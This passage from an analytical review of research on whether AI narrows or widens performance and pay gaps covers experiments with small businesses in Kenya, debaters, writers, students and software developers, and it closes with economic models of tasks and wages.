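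The researchers separated what people knew from how well they judged their own knowledge. Let $R$ be 1 when a person's judgement is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $K$ be the person's confidence in it, from 0.5 to 1. Then

$$\text{ability} = E[R], \qquad \text{calibration} = -\left|E[K]-E[R]\right|$$

where $E$ means the average over many photographs. Someone who is right 65% of the time but 75% sure on average has a calibration of −0.10. The best possible score is zero, which even a poor judge of faces can reach by being suitably unsure.

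People without AI were right 65.5% of the time, and AI added 6.9 percentage points on average. The gain depended on both traits:

$$\text{gain} \approx 6.16 - 2.16\,z_A + 1.35\,z_C$$

where $z_A$ and $z_C$ are a person's ability and calibration in SDs above the average. Someone one SD below average in ability but one SD above in calibration gained nearly 10 points. Someone with the opposite profile gained less than 3. Caplin and colleagues measured both traits on photographs without AI and the gains on different photographs, so regression to the mean cannot explain the pattern.

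Four-fifths of the participants were overconfident. Overconfident people tended to overrule the classifier when it was right, and underconfident people tended to follow it when it was wrong. Of the participants with AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

Less able people also tended to be worse calibrated, so those who could have gained the most from AI often didn't. AI reduced the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted accuracy from 5.84 points to 3.86, a fall of 34%. When the researchers simulated what would happen if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy, the spread fell to 2.30 points, 61% below its level without AI. The simulation assumes that people whose beliefs were corrected would gain as much as people whose beliefs were already correct. Short courses can improve calibration, but it is not yet known whether they also help people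 use AI.

Martin (2026), one of the co-authors, has since found the same pattern among professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* reanalysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI, and so did better calibrated ones. The gain differed by about half a percentage point of accuracy per SD of either trait, but the average gain was only half a point.

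### Education is not ability

Caplin and colleagues sorted people by ability, while the Argentine experiment sorted them by schooling. Able people tend to stay in education longer, but a technology can widen the productivity gap between education levels while narrowing the gap between ability levels. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, describe evidence that computers did this. Three of them had compared white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1954, who had little exposure to computers at work, with people born in the next two 15-year periods, who had more. Among people of similar cognitive ability, graduates' estimated productivity rose relative to that of people who had only finished school, while among people with the same education, the lead of the most able over the least able shrank.

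Lifetime earnings rose substantially for graduates in the lowest third of ability and fell slightly for other graduates. Computers therefore appear to have widened inequality when we compare education levels, but narrowed it when we compare people of different ability within each level. Bigoni and colleagues warn that much else changed in Britain over those decades, that the evidence comes from one country and that AI may not have the same effects as earlier computers.

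The Argentine participants took no ability test, so we can't tell whether the assistant made up for missing schooling, lower ability or both. If it mainly replaces things that people learn at university, such as how to structure a report, then a capable person who left school at 18 could compete with graduates. If it mainly makes up for lower ability, the less able graduate may benefit most, as with computers. Bigoni and colleagues predict that AI will favour abler people under tight deadlines, because asking good questions and checking answers takes effort, and will let others catch up when there is no rush. The Argentine participants had up to an hour for a 20-minute session.

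### Who chooses to use AI

In these experiments the researchers decided who had AI and often taught people how to use it, whereas in ordinary life people or their employers decide. Imas and Shukla argue that this difference explains why experiments tend to find that AI is equalising, while surveys find that its use is concentrated among people who are already ahead. In data on 18,000 Danish workers, for example, those who took up ChatGPT had been earning more than the others before it existed.

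In the United States, AI use rises steeply with income and education. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 found recent AI use in 40% of households with incomes under $25,000 and 77% of those with $150,000 or more. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports from the same survey that the figure was 46% for people whose education ended with high school and 75% for people with a bachelor's degree. It also cites a poll of American and British workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners.

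A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let $u_L$ and $u_H$ be the shares of less and more educated people who use AI, and suppose that users gain what the Argentine participants gained from access. The average gap between the groups is then

$$0.548 + 0.834\,u_H - 1.242\,u_L$$

If everyone uses AI, the gap is 0.14 SD. If the two groups use it at the Census rates of 75% and 46%, the gap is 0.60 SD, slightly wider than if nobody used AI. AI widens the gap whenever the less educated group's rate of use is below about two-thirds of the other group's. This is only an illustration, because the Census figures count use by anyone in the household for any purpose, and the people who choose to use AI may gain more or less than average. The calculation also compares people doing the same task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments of this kind can reveal little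 about inequality between occupations, where people do different work.

AI use has risen quickly since the Census survey. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. But *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that only 28% of American employees use it at work at least weekly. If less educated people catch up in their use of AI, the result should look more like the Argentine experiment.

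Employers can influence who uses AI. When Alibaba gave its support workers an AI tool, the lowest-rated workers used it most. Imas and Shukla cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of the rest, although firms with supportive leaders probably differ in other ways. Only a quarter of front-line employees had that support. Google research cited by Bailey found that a single training session tripled daily use among British women, who had been using AI less than men.

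The habit of using AI may also pass from parents to children. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers, and found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more.

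## Small businesses in Kenya: strong firms gained and weak firms lost

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI business advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya. The advice had no clear effect on average, but weaker businesses did worse with it and stronger ones probably did better. Among support workers, the weakest had gained most. A support worker can send an AI's reply to a customer unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which of the AI's ideas to try and bear the cost if they fail.

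### An adviser on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Some ran fast-food stands or poultry farms, and others ran "cybers", shops that sell internet access and printing. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 at the 5th percentile to about $340 at the 95th.

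The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. They instructed the adviser to avoid costly or high-tech ideas and to give three to five numbered suggestions at a time, and owners could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. The researchers also warned owners that the advice might be wrong and told them to think carefully about what to follow.

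The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization as a placebo, in case any offer of help prompts owners to think harder about their business. Earlier research suggested that such guides have almost no effect, and only one owner in the whole experiment later mentioned them.

Owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month in three surveys before the adviser became available and four in the two months after. The researchers combined these four figures into one index, measured in standard deviations. Almost all owners (97%) completed every survey, so dropouts are not a serious concern, but nobody checked the figures against the owners' accounts.

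### The losses are clearer than the gains

Access to the adviser raised the index by 0.05 SD on average (95% confidence interval: −0.06 to 0.16). The true effect could easily be zero and is unlikely to be close to the 0.4 SD found in some experiments on writing.

The researchers planned in advance to split the owners at the median of their earlier performance. In the latest version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and the stronger half "may have benefited by over 15%". The 2024 draft put the loss at about 8% and stated the gain without "may". The estimated difference between the two effects also fell, from 0.27 standard deviations in the draft to just over 0.20.

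There is good reason to be cautious about the gain. After correcting for the number of tests, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the weaker half's loss and 0.09 for the stronger half's gain. In the draft, the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.02 to 0.38 SD, or very roughly from a 2% loss to a 30% gain. The interval is wide because only about 160 of the stronger owners had the adviser and small businesses' incomes vary widely. In the months after the adviser became available, monthly profits averaged about 26,000 shillings, with an SD of 31,000.

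Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the study had a randomly assigned control group. The choice of scale matters more. The researchers had also planned to measure performance on a scale similar to a logarithm, which emphasises proportional changes, and the results were weaker on that scale. They set it aside because it turns businesses with no income into extreme outliers. That objection is reasonable, but the evidence is still stronger for a wider gap in shillings than for a wider proportional gap.

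A split at the median also can't show where losses turn into gains. An owner just below the median has more in common with one just above it than with the poorest owner in the sample. The split sorts businesses by income, which reflects capital and location as well as the owner's skill. A richer owner may get more from the same idea because they can afford to carry it out properly.

Some of the strong businesses' gain may also have come at their rivals' expense. Otis and colleagues think the strong owners probably didn't take customers from the weak ones in the experiment, since the sample was spread across Kenya. But they could have taken customers from businesses outside the experiment that had no AI adviser. If so, part of the gain was positional and would shrink once those rivals had AI too. The researchers note that widespread use might even increase price competition and lower profits.

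### Choosing among two dozen suggestions

There is little sign that the stronger owners asked better questions. Weaker owners sent 18.7 messages on average and stronger owners 15.5, and the median owner in each half received 15 suggestions. Both groups asked mostly about new business ideas, money, farming and finding customers. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the questions whether an owner was strong or weak, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It did no better with the adviser's answers. A test of this size could miss subtle differences, but nothing suggests that the weaker owners received much worse advice.

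In the surveys, owners described recent changes to their businesses in their own words. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on that share among stronger owners. But stronger owners with the adviser used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which suggests they made more specific changes. One had found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another had begun renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

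Discounts are easy to offer but also easy to get wrong. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% price cut halves the profit on each sale, so the shop has to sell twice as many to make the same total profit.

Two conversations that Otis and colleagues published in full illustrate how advice can miss or meet an owner's needs. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices because the supplier had, and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included bulk discounts and "buy one get one free", which are hard to afford when costs are rising. The seller later tried yoghurt, which failed. A fast-food seller from the stronger half objected that special dishes would cost more than local customers could pay, and that feedback from people passing through the nearby minibus station might not reflect what regulars wanted. The adviser then suggested cheap local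 ingredients and small trials. These are only two cases, and the first owner may have had a harder problem.

It is plausible that results differed because owners chose different advice, but this explanation is less certain than the difference itself. The researchers turned to the texts only after their planned survey questions, about topics such as management and innovation, had shown no consistent pattern. They did not assign owners particular advice to follow, so they can't show that discounts caused the losses. Something else was probably involved too, because if the extra 12 owners in every 100 who mentioned discounts or advertising had accounted for the whole 10% loss, each would have had to lose about 80% of their income. Other owners may have cut their prices more deeply than they otherwise would have, or made different mistakes that the word counts missed. Stronger owners were also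 more likely to credit the AI in their answers, and grateful owners may have exaggerated their profits. That could inflate the gain among strong firms, but it would not produce the loss among weak ones.

### Would a better adviser remove the need for judgement?

In the writing experiments, the AI's text was the finished product, and a weak writer who pasted it in did about as well as the AI. The Kenyan owners couldn't do the equivalent, because nobody can carry out two dozen suggestions at once, and some were bad for the business in question. A simple model shows how this can widen gaps. Suppose an owner receives $n$ suggestions whose effects on profit follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and SD $\sigma$, and carries out the one that looks best. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between how good a suggestion looks to the owner and how good it really is. The expected effect is then

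$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the number of SDs by which the best of $n$ suggestions typically beats the average, about 1.16 when there are five. Suppose the average suggestion lowers profit by 4% and the SD is 10 points. An owner with no judgement ($\rho=0$) loses 4%, and one with good judgement ($\rho=0.8$) gains about 5%. With 24 suggestions to choose from, the first owner still loses 4%, but the second gains nearly 12%.

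GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably give better advice. In this numerical example, if every suggestion becomes 8 points better, both owners do better, but the gap between them stays the same. The gap narrows only if the suggestions become more alike in quality or if the adviser picks the best one itself. An adviser that reliably picked the best one would make the owner's judgement less valuable, much as the Argentine assistant did with diagnosis. It would need the fast-food seller's knowledge of the customers. The Kenyan adviser had only what owners typed, but a newer one might get more information through the right questions or from the accounts.

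Otis and colleagues think the losses might be smaller with a model trained on more relevant information, or with more training for owners, who had only a five-minute introduction. But the researchers do not know whether weaker owners can learn to choose better advice or lack something more basic. Even with perfect advice, owners would still differ in how much money they had and how well they carried out the advice.

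### Debates, stories and exams

Other experiments have also found that stronger performers kept or extended their lead. In most of them, as in Kenya, people had to choose the good parts of the AI's output and apply them on their own.

Debating is a clear example because an opponent's next argument is hard to predict. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, ran a competition for 142 students at two Spanish universities. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half of them got 20 minutes of training and used ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) to prepare for the later rounds. The others could use only ordinary internet sources. Each student had three minutes to open and two to respond, and three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored the recordings.

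ChatGPT had no significant effect on average. But students on merit scholarships scored 33.75 points out of 50 with it and 30.2 without it, a difference of 11.8%. For other students the difference was 1.5%, which could be chance. The two groups scored almost the same without ChatGPT, so the gap between them came from using it. ChatGPT made the other students' positions clearer but did not make their evidence more credible. Roldán-Monés suggests that more able students were better at getting useful material from ChatGPT and at telling good evidence from bad.

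However, only about 21 of the 142 students had scholarships, so a few unusually good or bad debaters could have changed the result. A second comparison, based on first-round scores, used the whole sample and also showed gains only in the top half. The paper reports those gains as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Debates also have a winner, so part of the benefit is positional. Students with ChatGPT were about 10 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent without it, though this difference could be due to chance. When the opponent also had it, the advantage disappeared, since one of them still had to lose.

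The evidence on creative work is more mixed. In *Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity*, Luchini and colleagues tested 442 people across two studies. People who wrote more original stories alone also wrote more original ones with GPT-4o. Those who scored one SD higher without AI scored, on average, 0.42 SD higher with it. In the second study, creativity and intelligence predicted performance on quite different creative tasks done with AI (0.39 and 0.35, respectively). Ability still mattered when people used AI, but the studies don't show that abler people gained more from it.

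Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the opposite pattern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They let some writers request up to five AI-generated ideas for a short story, and the less creative writers improved most, although the more creative writers requested ideas just as often. The two findings are compatible, because weaker writers can gain more than stronger writers and still remain behind them.

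The student experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* suggested that skill with AI may itself become a source of inequality. In the experiment, Anand and Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. Those with ChatGPT scored 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for the rest. Beginners gained a lot from ChatGPT if they were good at questioning it and checking its answers, and much less if they were not.

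It is doubtful that AI also narrowed the old gaps, because neither grades nor prior knowledge clearly predicted who gained more, and equal gains would leave those gaps unchanged. Anand and Idan also don't make clear how they measured skill with AI. They say that students rated their own skill before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the remaining students in the two groups may not have been comparable.

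In their most practical result, beginners who received a map of the topics and an order in which to study them scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners who used ChatGPT without guidance. Their scores also varied less. The map seemed to help most where skill with AI was lowest, although both this pattern and the higher average could be due to chance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. More time with AI does not seem to have been enough in Kenya either, where owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week gained no more from the adviser than those who did not.

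## Software developers: studies that disagree

Software developers leave a detailed record of their work, so researchers can count their output more easily than a manager's or a lawyer's. Studies of this output still disagree about who gains most from AI. A set of company experiments found larger gains among newer employees, while a much larger study of open-source code found gains only among experienced developers.

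Both studies count steps in the same process. Developers keep a project's code in a shared repository, usually on a platform such as GitHub, and save each small batch of changes as a *commit*. When they finish a piece of work, they open a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. A *release* is a numbered version of the software made available to users.

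### Autocomplete at three companies

In June 2022, GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, which suggested code as a developer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, tested Copilot on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft and Accenture gave it to a random group of their developers, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to everyone in random order. Using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%, because developers' weekly output varies widely and many were slow to try the tool. At Microsoft,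 only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks.

Slow take-up also affects how to read the results. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access to Copilot opened 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. Most of them were not yet using it, so this corresponds to a gain of about 22% for those who were. (Neither figure is statistically significant by itself.)

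Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Among developers who used Copilot, those with less than the median time at the company increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and those with more increased it by 8% to 13%. The differences between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.21 for pull requests). The difference is statistically much clearer when developers are compared by whether they had access to Copilot, with pull requests rising 15% for newer employees and falling 5% for longer-serving ones. But newer employees were more likely to take up Copilot and keep using it, so this difference may come from how many people used the tool rather than how much it helped each user.

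Time at a company is also a poor measure of ability. Cui and colleagues came closest to testing compression directly when they sorted developers by how many pull requests they had opened before the experiment. The less productive half gained 33% and the more productive half 24%, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.65).

### Open-source code and Italy's ban

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) measured developers' use of AI rather than their access to it. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The researchers compared each developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers. Early-career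 developers showed no statistically significant gain, even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%.

In a 2025 draft of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues reported that newcomers used AI more heavily and reasoned that this would, other things equal, reduce inequality between junior and senior workers. The published results contradict that expectation and show that heavier use does not guarantee greater benefit.

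This evidence also has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the developers to use AI, so a new project could explain why a person both used more AI and made more commits. The classifier's mistakes make the measured effects too small, and if it makes more mistakes on beginners' code, it would understate their gain more. Open-source commits may be a poor guide to what junior developers do in paid jobs.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment to study activity on GitHub. Cruces and colleagues, in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, list the result among those in which AI favours experienced users, but they also write that productivity differences widened in favour of experienced users after the ban. If losing ChatGPT widened the gap, having it should have narrowed it, so the description conflicts with the classification.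 It is safest not to count the ban as evidence for either side.

### Handing over whole tasks

An autocomplete tool finishes a line or function that the developer has begun, while a coding agent takes on a whole task. The developer describes the change in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits it and runs commands until it has a result to return. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the best-known estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from autocomplete and chat.

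In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had sped them up by 20%. The trial had no beginners for comparison, and current models are far better than those the developers used.

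METR has found it hard to repeat the measurement. In a February 2026 update, it discussed selection problems, including in the tasks developers chose to submit, and proposed shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments (METR, 2026). If developers hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, an experiment will miss much of the benefit. The 19% slowdown is best read as a result about 2025.

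Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found more encouraging results for experienced developers. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he used data from 1,000 organisations with access to the code editor Cursor. The organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor added an agent, Plushcap reports, and developers accepted about 6% more of the agent's code for each standard deviation of experience. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation before any code, according to LeadDev.

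The pattern was reversed with autocomplete at Microsoft, where developers who had been less productive before the experiment accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.2% for the more productive. One possible reason is that experts had less use for suggested code they could easily write themselves, but were better at giving an agent a task it could do. Accepting more code does not necessarily mean producing more, and Sarkar's overall figure of 39% does not show who produced the extra work.

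The most detailed study of a single company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), finds little difference by seniority. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI, and by April 2026 the average number of pull requests had risen 2.09-fold. The main estimate, which allows for the many other changes at the company over those months, is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods give smaller and less certain effects.

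A simpler version of their analysis, which treats adoption as a single step, gives gains of 27% for the most junior engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the "staff" engineers above them. The differences between engineering grades are not statistically significant. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had written little code before.

| Study | Design | Tool and period | Measure of output | Result by experience |
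|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Three randomised trials | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–2023 | Pull requests, commits, builds | Newer staff gained more, but uncertain among users |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Same developers over time | Any AI-written Python, to end of 2024 | Commits | Gains only among seniors |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Italy's ban | ChatGPT, 2023 | GitHub activity | Unclear |
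| METR | Randomised trial | AI tools of early 2025 | Time per task | Experts only, 19% slower |
| Sarkar | Organisations before and after | Cursor's agent | Merged pull requests, accepted code | Experienced developers accepted more |
| He and colleagues | Staggered adoption at one company | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–2026 | Pull requests | No clear difference between engineering grades |

### Why experience helps in one study and not another

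The studies may disagree because some tested autocomplete and others tested agents. Autocomplete supplies syntax and standard code, which experienced developers already know, so it should help beginners most. Delegating to an agent requires describing the task clearly and checking the result carefully, which experienced developers should do better.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Daniotti and colleagues found gains only among senior developers in data that end in 2024, before agents were common, while the company that used agents heavily showed no clear difference between grades. But developers in 2024 could already ask a chatbot for an entire function, which they then had to check. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors are quicker to understand AI-written code and find its mistakes. The amount of code a developer has to judge at once may therefore matter more than the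 type of tool.

These studies also define "experience" differently. A developer with 20 years of practice who recently joined Microsoft counts as new in the trial there, but would probably count as senior on GitHub. Such a developer might gain from AI assistance both because they judge code well and because they do not yet know the company's codebase.

Familiarity with the code probably explains part of the disagreement. METR's developers knew their projects well, so explaining a task to AI and checking the answer could take longer than doing it themselves. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, where the core of the product dated from 2012. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause. But if old code depends on tacit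 knowledge about why earlier developers built it as they did, the people who have that knowledge may keep their lead longer.

Differences within a grade may be larger than differences between grades. At the same company, the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues. If productive people also use AI more, and that use causes the gains, AI widens the gap between them and everyone else. But heavy use could also be a result of high output, because people with a lot of work to do have more occasions to use AI.

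One way to reduce this problem is to compare weeks of heavy and light AI use for the same person. Heilman and colleagues did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks. According to DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, they also adjusted for the time each engineer spent coding. They report that engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use. This makes it more likely that AI use raises output, but does not show whether stronger engineers gain more from the same amount of use.

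### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

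The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. With all the tools, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before, but made only 2.8 times as many commits, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and published 1.3 times as many releases. The release figure excludes any effect of agents that work alone because, according to MIT Sloan, those agents cannot release software directly.

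The proportional gains were larger for less active developers, but this may not indicate compression, because activity on GitHub doesn't necessarily reflect ability. An excellent engineer who works mostly in private company repositories may look inactive. Someone who starts with very few commits can also easily double them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, fit it into the product and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one human stage and equal weights chosen for illustration, shows how strong this limit is:

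$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort at the later stage and $Y$ is finished software. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises finished software by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. More code also makes human effort more valuable. Increasing that effort by 1% raises finished software by 0.5% before AI, and by about 0.9% once the amount of code has doubled.

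It is less certain that the extra software is worth much. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or users have trouble finding them, and the data do not show which. If users' attention is limited, developers who can all build apps faster are competing for the same attention, so part of the gain from faster coding is positional.

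The company with the target has better evidence of real work, at least by its own measures. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. But He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, and they did not measure what the added code achieved.

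### Is reviewing the scarce skill?

In November 2026, METR reported that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A developer's baseline ability can still be measured, but it is less useful for predicting what they will produce with AI. For example, two developers who accept the same model's answer without reading it produce equally good work.

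Developers differ again if they have to specify the task or catch the model's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 4 tasks in 10, and that a strong reviewer catches 80% of the failures and a weak one 30%. The strong reviewer misses 0.8 failures on average and the weak one 2.8. If a better model fails on only 1 task in 20, but each developer delegates 80 tasks instead of 10, there are still 4 failures, and the strong reviewer still catches 2 more than the weak one. The advantage per task is an eighth of what it was, but the advantage per developer is unchanged. A better model therefore makes reviewing skill less valuable only if the amount of delegated work grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

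Reviewers' time, at least, seems to have become scarce at the company with the target. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

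Scarce time is not quite the same as scarce skill, though. The company did not get more careful review from its people. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, in which case human review is also losing value. Or the damage may take longer to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands. Reversals are too crude a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

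None of the large studies tested how well individual developers specify or review work. They sorted people by time at the company, experience on GitHub, job grade or past activity, which are at best indirect measures of those skills. A better experiment would give developers AI-written changes with known faults, count the faults they find, and check whether that score predicts the value of what they produce with an agent. Self-assessment would not be an adequate substitute, because METR's developers badly misjudged their own speed.

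If reviewing stays valuable, junior developers need a way to learn it. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, give further results from the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on the later test. The test covered reading code, finding faults in it and understanding concepts, which is close to what a reviewer has to do.

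The model that Aouad and colleagues build shows how this could widen gaps over time. In its simplest form, skill $s$, effort $e$ and AI assistance $a$ add up, and a worker makes an effort only until the total reaches a level $x^*$, beyond which more effort isn't worth the trouble:

$$e=\max(0,\;x^*-s-a)$$

If $x^*$ is 10, a junior with a skill of 3 puts in an effort of 7 and a senior with a skill of 7 puts in an effort of 3. AI assistance worth 2 lowers these efforts to 5 and 1. Both workers produce the same output as before, so an employer who looked only at output would see no change. But if people learn through effort, the junior is now learning more slowly.

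When Aouad and colleagues' model includes unreliable AI and differences in how well people notice its errors, the workforce can split into high-skill and low-skill groups. People with an early advantage make more effort, which widens the gap. The result depends on workers ignoring the long-term effect of AI on their own skill. An employer could counteract this by training juniors or having them do some work without AI, but that reduces output now, and employers who are hiring fewer juniors have less reason to do this.

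## From performance to pay: what economic models predict

Most of the studies so far measured what people produce with AI. Their earnings also depend on how much buyers will pay for the product and how many other people can supply it. A smaller performance gap on one task can therefore come with a smaller, unchanged or larger pay gap.

One reason is that people on different pay usually do different work. In an example from Lichtinger, a first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos while a partner manages clients and develops strategy. If researchers gave both the same memo to write, AI might well help the associate more. In the firm, though, a partner with an AI that drafts good memos may hire fewer associates.

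Pay also depends on the price of the work and on whether newcomers can enter. Of the three invented workers, the one who started out best lost money once the price fell far enough, even though the three faced no newcomers. If AI also lets outsiders do the work, the price will probably fall further.

### A better tool can reopen the gap

Even before prices and hiring change, narrower performance gaps in an experiment with today's AI are a poor guide to what a better AI will do. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, explain why with a model in which a job consists of two tasks and workers hand a task to AI whenever the AI does it better than they do.

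Suppose output is the sum of the two tasks. Worker X has a skill of 2 on the first task and 6 on the second, and worker Y has 8 and 4. AI can do only the first task.

| AI's skill on the first task | X's output | Y's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Y ahead by 4 |
| 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 4 = 12 | X ahead by 2 |
| 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 4 = 14 | X ahead by 2 |

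AI with a skill of 6 on the first task closes the gap because X uses it and Y has no reason to. Once AI reaches 8, the two workers perform equally on that task, and only X's lead on the second remains. If AI instead had a skill of 6 on the second task, Y would gain and X would not, and the gap would widen from 4 to 6.

The general version of the model is

$$Y_i=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max(L_{i1},A)^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}L_{i2}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

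where $L_{i1}$ and $L_{i2}$ are worker $i$'s skills at the two tasks and $A$ is AI's skill at the first. The number $\rho$, which is at most 1, says how easily strength in one task makes up for weakness in the other. When it is 1 the tasks add up, as they do for X and Y. Benzell and Myers find that the effect of a better AI depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks, and on whether AI has overtaken one worker or both.

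If one worker is better at both tasks, the gap in output narrows while AI's skill lies between theirs and usually widens once AI has passed them both. Suppose output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together ($\rho$ close to 0), and that a weak worker has skills of 4 and 4 and a strong one 9 and 9. Without AI they produce 4 and 9. With AI of skill 9 on one task they produce 6 and 9, with AI of skill 16 they produce 8 and 12, and with AI of skill 36 they produce 12 and 18. The gap falls from 5 to 3, then rises to 4 and 6 because better AI on one task adds more to the output of the worker who is better at the other task.

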